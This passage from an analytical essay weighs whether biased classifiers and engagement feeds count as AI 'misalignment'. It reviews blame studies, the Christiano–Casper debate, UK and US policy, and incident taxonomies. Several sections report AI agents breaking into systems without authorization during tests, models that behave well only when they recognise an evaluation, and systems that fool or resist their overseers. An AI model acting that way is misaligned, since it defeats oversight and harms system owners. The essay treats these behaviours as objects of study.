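These studies also don't show that calling an algorithm "misaligned" instead of "biased" reduces outrage. Nearly all of them compare an algorithm with a person, but both words would describe an algorithm. The study that comes closest to testing wording had 737 participants. The same hiring algorithm was described either as "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own, or as a tool that computes information. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues think people also forgive a human-like machine more readily, which would cancel the effect of the perceived prejudice on outrage. They didn't ask participants about the company in that study.

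The explanation based on prejudice isn't settled either. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This is a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the eight published studies, but one researcher worked on both and their results conflict.

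Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants stories about a more capable system. A widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. In one version, the user tells it to. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses hacking. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal, after he mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 in the first version, 50 in the second and 49 in the third. He got less blame when he hadn't ordered the crime, which seems reasonable, but giving the AI more autonomy didn't reduce it further.

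A later experiment added the AI's developer, which had either ignored a worrying test result or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role at roughly 80 out of 100 in both versions. Including the developer reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user but hardly changed how they judged the AI. This is good evidence that a highly autonomous AI doesn't automatically shield its developer. But participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong, which they wouldn't learn from a report that merely calls a system misaligned.

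Carro and Lagnado also found a result that supports the critics. They described the AI to some participants as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, these participants rated his blame at 28, compared with 50 among people who had read about a single AI. His conduct was the same in both stories, so the technical detail seems to have drawn blame away from him. However, the groups were recruited for separate experiments and had average ages of about 45 and 38, so other differences might explain part of the gap. The result also may not carry over to a company, because the person who benefited was an ordinary user.

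Neither research team compared "misalignment" with another word for the same event. Carro and Lagnado call some of their scenarios "misalignment", but their experiments vary the AI's autonomy, people's roles and the number of actors.

The claim that "misalignment" hides who made a decision is a reasonable guess, but it has not been tested directly. A test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could give three groups the same story about the health score, changing only whether the score "discriminated", "was biased" or "was misaligned". They could then ask participants how much they blame the manufacturer and the hospital, and whether they favor retraining, compensation or an investigation. Half of each group should also be told who chose the cost label, because naming that person may matter more than the choice of word.

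### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recount that some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who thought the letter focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* adds that the debate over existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival, leaves out the people whom AI systems affect most, especially marginalized groups. If these critics are right, an ethics researcher who adopts the safety side's vocabulary may help draw attention away from her own subject.

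*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

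In an announcement from the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that making readers worry about extinction makes them worry less about bias. But critics of the pause letter were also complaining about what governments and companies do, which the experiments didn't test. A forum post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, therefore goes too far in treating the finding as proof that the charge of distraction is false.

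Research on one problem can lose funding to research on another even when the public worries about both. Relatively few officials, donors and companies decide who gets research money, and they could move all of it from audits of lending software to research on rogue AI without changing the average answer in a public survey. Alarm about extinction could also enlarge the total budget so that both kinds of research get more. Finding out which happened would require following the same funders over several years and estimating what they would have funded otherwise. The £15 million for the Alignment Project is a loss to research on bias only if some of it would have gone there.

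The experiments also measured the effect of a few more headlines on people who had probably already seen plenty of coverage of AI and extinction. Years of such coverage might affect what editors assign and what legislators put on their agendas, even if one more article doesn't change its readers' concerns.

Research on public campaigns supports the finding about public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned about AI when a message deals with harms in their own lives, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and mental health problems. Ethics researchers would therefore probably gain little public attention by describing bias in the language of AI safety, since the public already cares more about the kind of harm they study. Any extra attention would most likely come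 from funders and AI companies, whose decisions a public survey doesn't measure.

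## What alignment researchers gain and lose

Funders and AI companies also decide how much research gets done on advanced AI, so alignment researchers have a stake in what "misalignment" covers. If a biased health score counts as misaligned, their field has real cases to study and more people might join it. But they may also have to share the field's name and funding with work that doesn't address AI systems that deceive their overseers.

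### Real cases and real users

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had to invent an office-cleaning robot to explain what a wrong objective does. A researcher can now use the health score instead, with its inputs, its label and a retrained version for comparison. Real cases also include details that nobody would think to invent. For example, doctors could overrule the score, but they corrected very little of its bias. This matters because many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on a person who approves or rejects what the system proposes.

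Feeds let researchers test methods on people who have their own reasons for using the product. In the six-month experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues, the new rankings slightly improved relations between political parties and slightly worsened people's experience of social media. Anyone who wants an AI to serve both its user and other people will face the same conflict. A simulation could easily have left it out.

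The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper makes the fullest case for these gains in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*. He argues that safety researchers should work much more on self-driving cars, recommenders, biased systems and other present uses of AI. He thinks these problems matter in themselves. He also finds it incredibly hard to imagine society solving them without developing tools and policies that it could reuse when the stakes are higher. To make recommenders serve people well, for instance, researchers would need to get much better at inferring what people truly want rather than what they seem to want.

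Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, doubted that this lesson would help him. He answered that almost everything he cares about concerns very simple human preferences. A system doesn't need to understand anyone's taste in documentaries to know that people would object if it took over a power station. He thinks the hard part is getting a capable system to respect that objection, and that researchers wouldn't learn how to do that by building a better feed.

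### Laws and allies

Casper argues that discriminatory AI forces legislators and courts to define harm and give victims some recourse, and that the resulting bureaucracy could slow the release of more dangerous systems. When he wrote, this was mostly a hope. Since then a Los Angeles jury has found Meta and YouTube negligent, and the European Commission has accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risks of its feed.

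The European duties seem more useful for advanced AI than the verdict does. A company that has to look for risks before anyone proves an injury might catch a dangerous model in time. Kaley could sue only after years of harm, which would be too long to wait with a system capable of catastrophe. Christiano expected the right rules for catastrophic risk to be extremely different from those for discrimination, though he thought some might be repurposed. The case supports his view, since much of the trial depended on a law about other people's posts that has little to do with rogue AI.

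Casper also hopes to gain allies. He reports conversations with people who sympathized with the safety community but hesitated to get involved because they felt it dismissed them. A deep learning researcher replied that the community did seem cliquey and dismissive. Another commenter pointed out that alignment researchers and academics sometimes do nearly the same work. For example, Redwood Research, an alignment organization, had worked on stopping language models from describing physical harm, and academics had long studied safe language generation.

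Casper also claims that there is "virtually no downside" to being more popular. The first commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that the technophiles who build AI regard most people working on present-day safety as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so existential safety researchers would do better to keep their distance from present-day safety work and become trusted colleagues of the builders. Someone else replied that many builders sympathize with at least some ethical concerns, and that people in research labs often see such strategic distancing as vaguely dishonest. This second commenter thought safety researchers should simply say whether work on bias is good or bad.

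The second commenter has the better policy, but the first is right that winning over ethics researchers could lose some engineers. Nobody has measured either effect. It is also unclear how much the word "misalignment" would help. Bristow and colleagues find it euphemistic for a decision that deprives someone of a job, so alignment researchers who use it to show goodwill may annoy ethics researchers, and working on the problems those researchers study seems safer.

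### Christiano's worry about backlash

Casper was replying to a short 2022 post by Christiano, published soon after ChatGPT came out. Christiano agreed that existing systems are misaligned, in the sense that they often do things their designers didn't want, and he thought researchers should test alignment methods on them. But he worried that if companies used the methods to train extremely cautious chatbots and held these up as the great success of alignment, frustrated users might end up "associating the whole problem of alignment with 'making AI systems inoffensive'", in the passage Casper quotes. Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%, and he didn't want a quarrel over content policies to undermine efforts to prevent it.

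Christiano's readers supplied some early evidence. One wrote that Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data without sexual images. The new version seemed to draw people worse, apparently because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of them. Some users decided in response that they needed to train their own models. Another reader complained that "alignment" had already come to mean forcing AI to express the correct politics, which was the impression Christiano had feared. He replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT than political correctness.

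This worry applies to some harms much more than others. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject annoys its user. But a hospital would annoy hardly anyone by training its health score to predict illness instead of cost, and a feed with fewer insults might even be popular. An alignment researcher could therefore call the cost-based score misaligned at little risk, while staying out of arguments over what a chatbot may say about abortion.

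Casper did not object to the worry, but he thought the safety community's failure to engage with present problems was a much bigger source of backlash. He called this "empirically, overwhelmingly clear", which is too strong a claim to rest on some negative press and his own conversations. Both men could easily be right, because Christiano was thinking of users who resent restrictions and Casper was thinking of researchers who resent being ignored.

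They disagreed more deeply about whether a tool for one problem helps with the other. Christiano's example was anomaly detection, which for a self-driving car means noticing that the road looks unlike anything in its training. His own research aimed at subtler anomalies. A system might have learned to report what a person would say instead of what is true, and the two could differ once it was able to fool people permanently. Or it might behave well when it recognizes that it is being evaluated, then act differently once it believes it is free. A reviewer who wanted safer cars would find this research bizarre, and Christiano thought it would be somewhat dishonest to accept support from people who had mistaken it for work on cars.

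The reply to one participant was that every misaligned model has some inputs that make it do bad things, so a tool that can find the well-hidden ones should find others too. Another participant offered a lie detector for AI as a counterexample, because a self-driving car usually crashes when it can't perceive the road well enough, and then there is no lie to detect. The reply was that researchers can apply the same underlying method to something other than truthfulness.

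Karvonen and Marks give this defense some support. They reduced hiring bias by finding and neutralizing patterns inside a language model, and researchers also hope to use such techniques to detect deception. But work on bias doesn't obviously help alignment research in return. The health score's engineers fixed most of the bias by choosing a better label, which taught them nothing about how to catch a system that hides what it is doing.

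### Conflation and lost credit

A commenter on Casper's post objected that all his claims might be true without supporting his title. The commenter argued that research on detecting deception requires people to imagine systems more capable than present ones, and that it might not get done if the field weren't separate. Casper replied that by "separate" he had meant "disjoint" and that he saw the two fields as overlapping, so he and the commenter disagreed about little besides the title.

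Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that large alliances often recruit people by getting them to conflate concepts they care about, such as "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety". He calls these "conflationary alliances". Suppose a fairness researcher, a chatbot company and someone who studies deceptive AI all sign a letter asking for more alignment funding without agreeing on what "alignment" means. Each can sign sincerely, but they discover that they wanted different things only when someone has to choose which projects to fund.

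Critch also rejects the idea that technical alignment work helps humanity regardless of who uses it, since an obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one. He wants technical researchers to think about who will use their ideas and for what, which is close to what Crawford and Calo asked for in 2016. So he would let the two communities share a great deal, as long as they keep separate names for separate problems.

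Other safety researchers fear that the word will lead funders to support projects that look like alignment but miss its core. They also complain that other people take over every new term they invent for that core. Nobody seems to have measured how much money has been misdirected this way. A sensible rule from the same debate is to set a low bar for making allies in other fields and a high bar for funding projects.

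The more serious loss may be that harder work gets less credit. If progress on bias counts as progress on alignment, a company can present falling bias scores as evidence that its models are becoming safer in general. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would score just as well. Safety researchers who count bias as misalignment should therefore insist that companies report bias results separately from results on harder alignment problems.

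### From feeds to advanced AI

This bears on premise 4 of the bridging argument, that a biased classifier or an engagement-ranked feed fails in the same way researchers fear advanced AI will. The table compares them feature by feature.

| Feature | Feeds and classifiers | The advanced AI that researchers fear | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Cost stands in for illness, and replies stand in for interest | A rater's approval or a test score stands in for good work | Yes |
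| Feedback loops | Police records send officers back to the same streets, and publishers write what the ranking rewards | A model learns from text and ratings that earlier models influenced | Mostly |
| Slow correction | Facebook's staff knew of specific harms well before managers acted | Companies face similar commercial pressure | Yes, as a lesson about companies |
| Planning | Most systems score one case or one post at a time | The system chooses many steps toward a distant goal | No |
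| Awareness of being tested | A classifier gives the same input the same score in an audit and in use | The system may behave well because it recognizes the test | No |
| Resistance to correction | Managers may resist, but the software doesn't | The system itself may try to prevent changes | No |

The rows about planning and resistance need some care. Vendrov and Shah disagreed over how far ahead feeds trained by reinforcement learning plan. Managers, advertisers and users who like the product can all block a change to a feed, but the feed itself has no way to oppose one. If an engineer with permission changes the weight on replies, the new ranking will follow the new weight.

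The analogy is weakest for systems that can detect when they are being tested, because audits of bias and feeds rely on software that can't. Obermeyer and colleagues could trust the health score's behavior on past patients because the program couldn't distinguish an audit from normal use. The European investigators who studied TikTok kept their methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare. With an advanced system, they might also have to hide their methods from the software, which would be much harder if it could detect from small details that a test account didn't belong to a real person.

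Auditors of feeds and classifiers can also usually find out the right answer. They ask users whether they wanted to see a post, or they count a patient's chronic conditions. Christiano made the same point about cars, for which engineers can collect reliable data on what happened. He worries about cases where people can't check the answer, perhaps because the system is better than they are at the task.

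If a large platform replaced engagement with a measure of what its users want on reflection, and experiments confirmed that users and the public were better off, this would be good evidence that people can measure considered wishes well enough to build a product on them, and that a company can give up a profitable proxy. It would provide very little evidence about whether the same method would work on a system that could plan around it. Vendrov and Nixon hoped that work on recommenders would help align far more capable AI. By this reasoning, it could help much more with choosing the goal than with making a capable system pursue it.

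A failure would be more informative than a success. The software behind a simple ranking doesn't resist correction, and companies can reverse any change they make to it. If they still can't correct it after years of warnings, it would be rash to expect them to do better with a system that is harder to understand and more valuable to them. This inference is about companies and regulators, so it doesn't depend on premise 4. A safety researcher can learn from Facebook's slow response without claiming that its feed resembles a superhuman machine.

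### Britain separates bias from security

Governments can also make it easier or harder to group bias with safety. On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, bias can't have been a large part of its work, and the sentence about bias was mainly a public statement that the topic was outside the institute's focus.

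Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He said the change brought the institute into line with public expectations. His department would keep addressing bias through other programs, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work to reduce discrimination by AI. He also cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said the country could not safely ignore these risks.

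The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, among the critics of the change. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the turn toward defense, arguing that AI models used for national security carry significant risks of their own, including cyber vulnerabilities.

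Before the renaming, a researcher who called bias an alignment problem could fit within an institute for AI safety. The renamed institute said it would not focus on bias, so her definition of alignment now included work outside its priorities. In his letter, Kyle kept a place for alignment in the narrow sense, and the institute now runs the £15 million Alignment Project. Alignment researchers in Britain therefore had a financial reason to keep bias out of their definition, though there is no sign that they asked for the separation.

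### "Woke AI" in American policy

The United States at first treated the two subjects alike. In March 2025, according to Biometric Update, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In June the government renamed that institute too, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. It assigned the center to evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

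President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), addresses bias by telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means they don't slant their answers toward dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

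The order's unusual definition of DEI includes both discrimination by race or sex, which many fairness researchers try to prevent, and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which they use to explain what they find. A vendor could cite the order in support of the test by Karvonen and Marks, who found language models favoring Black and female job candidates. But it might also worry about a model that mentions systemic racism when asked why lenders reject more applicants in one district.

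The order also attributes bad model behavior to a wrong objective. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders because, according to the order, its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. In Gabriel and Ghazavi's terms, this is an accusation of social value misalignment, with the government's values as the standard. Safety researchers who adopt the wide definition can expect politicians of every kind to use it against systems they dislike.

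Vought, the White House budget director, has since issued guidance on carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules and requires them to put the principles into new contracts for language models. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests on pairs of politically opposed prompts. Vought also tells agencies to check the "alignment" of free, open-source models with the principles. He probably didn't mean the word in a technical sense, but this is close to the association that Christiano feared. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

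The Department of Energy put the guidance into effect in May through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). In October the Pentagon issued its own contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors must respond within 15 business days when the Pentagon notifies them of an AI answer that seems to break the rules (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

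All these rules cover what the government buys, mainly language models, so they don't forbid anyone from studying a biased health score or a commercial feed. They probably affect vocabulary indirectly, because a company that sells to the government now has a reason to describe its work on discrimination as work on accuracy or neutrality rather than as part of a broader program of safety and social values.

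Keeping bias separate from alignment might not have protected safety work. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already promised that the department's AI "will not be woke", gave the company a deadline to drop its restrictions. Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for firms from foreign adversaries, and that Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". In October Anthropic was still asking a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

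Neither restriction concerned fairness between groups, but officials still called them "woke", so an alignment researcher who avoids the subject of bias may be called that too. Anthropic's association with ethical causes may have made the attack easier, but the dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI, and it would probably have happened anyway.

The same administration later endorsed some of what safety researchers ask for. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29. The companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. This is modest evidence for Christiano's approach, since politicians who had spent more than a year attacking "woke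 AI" supported measures against AI that acts without permission.

### Intrusions by AI agents under test

By then, some recent cases supported the fear. In July and August 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into computer systems without authorization during tests.

How much such a case reveals about misalignment depends on what the testers asked for. If they told an agent to attack a practice target and accidentally left a real one within reach, the agent may have been doing roughly what they wanted. If, to raise its score, the agent crossed a boundary they had set, it was pursuing the wrong goal.

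The debate between Christiano and Casper long predates these incidents, and nobody seems to have argued publicly about whether the incidents make feeds and classifiers less useful as evidence. They probably do for some purposes. Someone who wants to show that an AI system can take a series of harmful, unauthorized steps no longer needs to use a news feed as evidence. An intrusion of this kind probably involves some planning, which feeds mostly lack. The intrusion is weaker evidence about resistance to correction, because breaking into a computer is different from trying to avoid being switched off.

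Feeds remain the better evidence on other questions. An intrusion is a discrete event, and once it is discovered, few people will dispute that it was wrong. Feeds have affected millions of people for years, often without their noticing, and the resulting internal documents, large experiments and court cases show how companies respond when a harm is slow and profitable. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a company will act on an ambiguous warning will learn more from Facebook's ranking than from an intrusion.

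The incidents may also do more than a shared term could to build the alliance Casper wanted. Ethics researchers have long objected that safety researchers care about hypothetical harms, but an unauthorized intrusion is an actual harm. Researchers from both communities can investigate the usual accountability questions, such as who configured the test and what the company already knew about the risk, without first agreeing on whether a biased loan program has the same fault.

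## Recording the verdict in incident databases and risk taxonomies

An incident coder usually has to put each case in a category, whereas investigators can study an agent's intrusion and a biased loan program without agreeing on a word for either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) divides existing schemes into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify the harm it caused. Under a scheme sorted by harm, the health score goes with discrimination and the intrusion goes with security breaches, even if both systems had the wrong objective. Under a scheme sorted by cause, the two could share a code. Such a scheme might also separate the health score from a face classifier that performs badly on darker-skinned women, because the classifier had too little data rather than a bad label.

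The table covers six schemes. The first is the domain taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which the initiative also uses in its incident tracker. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, hosts the next two. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harms, and the other, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), classifies technical causes. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies. The last three rows cover two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

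| Scheme | Do bias and misalignment share a category? | Where feeds go | Several codes per case? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domains, as used in the tracker | No | No category of their own | No | A language model |
| CSET | No, it sorts harms | Under the harm they caused | Yes | CSET's annotators |
| GMF | No, but one case can carry both labels | "Content Recommendation", as a system goal | Yes | Expert annotators |
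| International report, 2025 | They share a chapter | Outside its subject | It doesn't code cases | Its expert writers |
| International report, 2026 | No, bias has no section | Outside its subject | It doesn't code cases | Its expert writers |
| EU Code of Practice | They share a list of risk sources | Outside its subject | Yes | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

### One code for the health score

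MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Bias fits subdomains 1.1, "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", and 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups". Misalignment has its own subdomain, 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The definition of 7.1 is broader than its title, which suggests a rogue machine. It covers systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or with human goals or values, "especially the goals of designers or users", and includes cases where people introduced the fault during design. The health score arguably meets all three definitions.

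*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes the domain taxonomy as sorting risks by their effects. That is true of 1.1 (discrimination), but 7.1 (misalignment) is a way of failing that could lead to discrimination or many other effects. A case can easily involve both. Because the tracker's coders must choose exactly one category from each taxonomy (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026), a coder who chooses discrimination has to leave out misalignment. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, avoids this by assigning each incident one or more domains based on MIT's.

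In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124*, the record for the health score, an automatic classifier chose 1.1. It also filled in MIT's separate causal taxonomy, which covers who or what caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and when it arose. The classifier gave the cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". "Unintentional" seems right, but "AI" is doubtful. According to the database's *MIT* page, the cause is human when a risk comes from human actions such as choosing poor training data, and choosing cost as the label is a similar action. The record is a good example for critics who fear that technical language hides decision-makers, although it does not contain the word "misalignment".

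The causal taxonomy counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a harm that a company foresees and accepts is intentional even if the company didn't want anyone to suffer. This roughly separates mistakes from choices, but each case gets only one answer, so the taxonomy can't record that a mistake later became a choice.

The same page has counts for 988 incidents. The classifier assigned 115 of them to 1.1 and 261 to domain 7, which covers safety failures and limitations. It put 253 of those 261 in 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". That leaves about eight for 7.1, the misalignment code, and three other subdomains together, so fewer than 1% of the incidents are coded as misalignment. The share is this low partly because the health score, and probably other cases like it, count as discrimination instead. Someone who relied on this figure would conclude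 that misalignment is very rare.

These counts use an older version of the taxonomy with 23 subdomains. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *incident overview* reports that malicious actors are still the biggest domain in the larger set and safety failures the second biggest.

### Complaints about YouTube under three codes

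No MIT subdomain is meant for feeds that rank posts by the wrong measure. The closest is 3.2, "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", which mentions filter bubbles. But its definition covers "highly personalized AI-generated misinformation", and most complaints about feeds are about how they rank content made by people. The classifier put 105 of the 109 misinformation incidents in 3.1, "False or misleading information", which leaves only about four of the 988 incidents for 3.2.

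Complaints about YouTube's recommendations have different codes in the AI Incident Database. *Incident 305* concerns an advocacy group's allegation that the system's focus on views and watch time led people to climate misinformation. This is plainly a complaint about an objective, but its code is 3.1. A record about videos of self-harm has the code 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content", and one about the 2015 Paris attacks has 4.1, "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

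The classifier also assigned 4.1 to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 263*, about a young man whom YouTube's recommendations allegedly drew toward the far right. That code belongs to the domain for malicious actors and misuse, yet the same record lists the cause as AI and the intent as unintentional. An earlier copy of the record had the same description but was coded 1.2. A researcher who searched by category for harms from engagement ranking would miss many cases and might get a different set next year.

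Incidents involving feeds are hard to count even with good categories. Sidhu and colleagues list two open problems, which are whether harm that one system spreads across many people is one incident or many, and when an incident ends. Facebook's ranking, for example, affected users for years while the company kept changing the weights. The database also seems to have two records for COMPAS, one under the program's name and one under Northpointe, the company that made it.

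Harms from feeds are probably underrepresented too. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, so databases depend on affected people to report them. Readers may not notice that the posts in their feeds have gradually become angrier, so they may be less likely to report harm than an applicant who knows she was rejected.

### Technical causes and the evidence they need

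GMF lets annotators record both bias and a wrong objective for the same incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2023), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, describe how expert annotators apply it. They start with the system's purpose, which is nearly always clear from news reports, and look up earlier incidents with the same purpose. They use those incidents and their own expertise to infer which technology the system used, and then what probably went wrong. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. An incident can have several causes, such as biased data and an opaque system that kept anyone from diagnosing the problem.

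In a preview copy of the AI Incident Database, the potential failures listed for YouTube Kids, an app that showed children disturbing videos, include "Distributional Bias" and the taxonomy's label "Misaligned Objective". The database's public record of the case, *Incident 1*, has the MIT code 1.2, for toxic content. The same event therefore counts as toxic content when sorted by harm, and possibly as misalignment when sorted by cause.

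The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists distributional bias as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. "Misaligned Objective" isn't among the five most common labels for known or potential failures, so it applies to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and 15 as a potential one. The page lists content recommendation as a known goal in 16 incidents.

Coders need access to a system to sort its incidents by cause reliably. In the first batch that Pittaras and McGregor describe, roughly half of the labels were only "potential". An older CSET taxonomy had the same problem. One of its codes, "Specification", applied when a system's behavior didn't align with the true intentions of its designer or operator, which is close to the narrow sense of misalignment. The coder entered "Unknown/unclear" for YouTube Kids, which was probably right because reporters had described the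 videos but not what YouTube's engineers were trying to achieve.

Expert coding is also slow. Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12% of the database, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET codes. Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy had been applied to the whole database. They still consider having several useful, because each helps answer different questions.

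*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) codes failure and harm separately in its analysis of 499 incidents. It finds that most came from the way people used a system but harmed people other than the user. A single code per case would have hidden this pattern.

### Bias in the international report and European code

The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI. That includes biased chatbots but excludes recommender feeds and health scores. The 2025 edition had a chapter on risks from malfunctions, with sections on reliability, bias and loss of control, and it discussed misalignment mainly as a possible route to loss of control. It therefore treated bias and misalignment as different problems within the same category.

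The 2026 edition kept the sections on reliability and loss of control but dropped the one on bias. This seems to reflect a narrower focus on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, not a finding that models were no longer biased. A policy drafter who copied the newer edition's structure would still end up without a section on bias.

The European Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of the four, but an appendix lists "discriminatory bias" alongside misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values among the model tendencies that can give rise to serious risks.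 This is what one would expect from sorting first by harm and then by cause. The appendix also lists intent and values separately, so a drafter can use it for both the narrow and the wide sense of "misalignment".

Legal duties to report an incident mostly don't depend on whether it is called misalignment. Sidhu and colleagues quote the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify whatever its cause is called. California's law on frontier models instead lists events such as loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A biased health score would not be reportable under that law even if everyone agreed it was misaligned.

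### How often coders agree

The June update from the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports a pilot study in which two expert reviewers separately coded ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only fair on the severity of harm (0.31) and moderate on the risk level under the AI Act (0.56). Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. For domains and subdomains, the study measured how often the reviewers chose the same category. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves that rate by 10 percentage points, so it is weak evidence of how reliably reviewers agree.

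The two reviewers then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. On severity, domain and cause, several models matched the agreed answers at least as closely as the reviewers had originally matched each other. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. With revised instructions, the best model reached the reviewers' level of agreement on all five taxonomies, but the researchers developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones. They plan a larger study.

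Two earlier checks had similar results. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot-checks that the tracker's severity ratings were off by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 300 harms reported in the news, using MIT's seven domains. The model's average F1 score was 0.90, where 1 means it found every case in each domain and added no wrong ones.

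An agreement score of 0.90 is good, but coders can agree on a category without examining the system's objective. Two coders can reliably put the health score under discrimination after reading that it disadvantaged Black patients, without knowing that it predicted costs. None of these studies measured whether coders agree that a system had the wrong objective, which is the judgment that "misalignment" requires.

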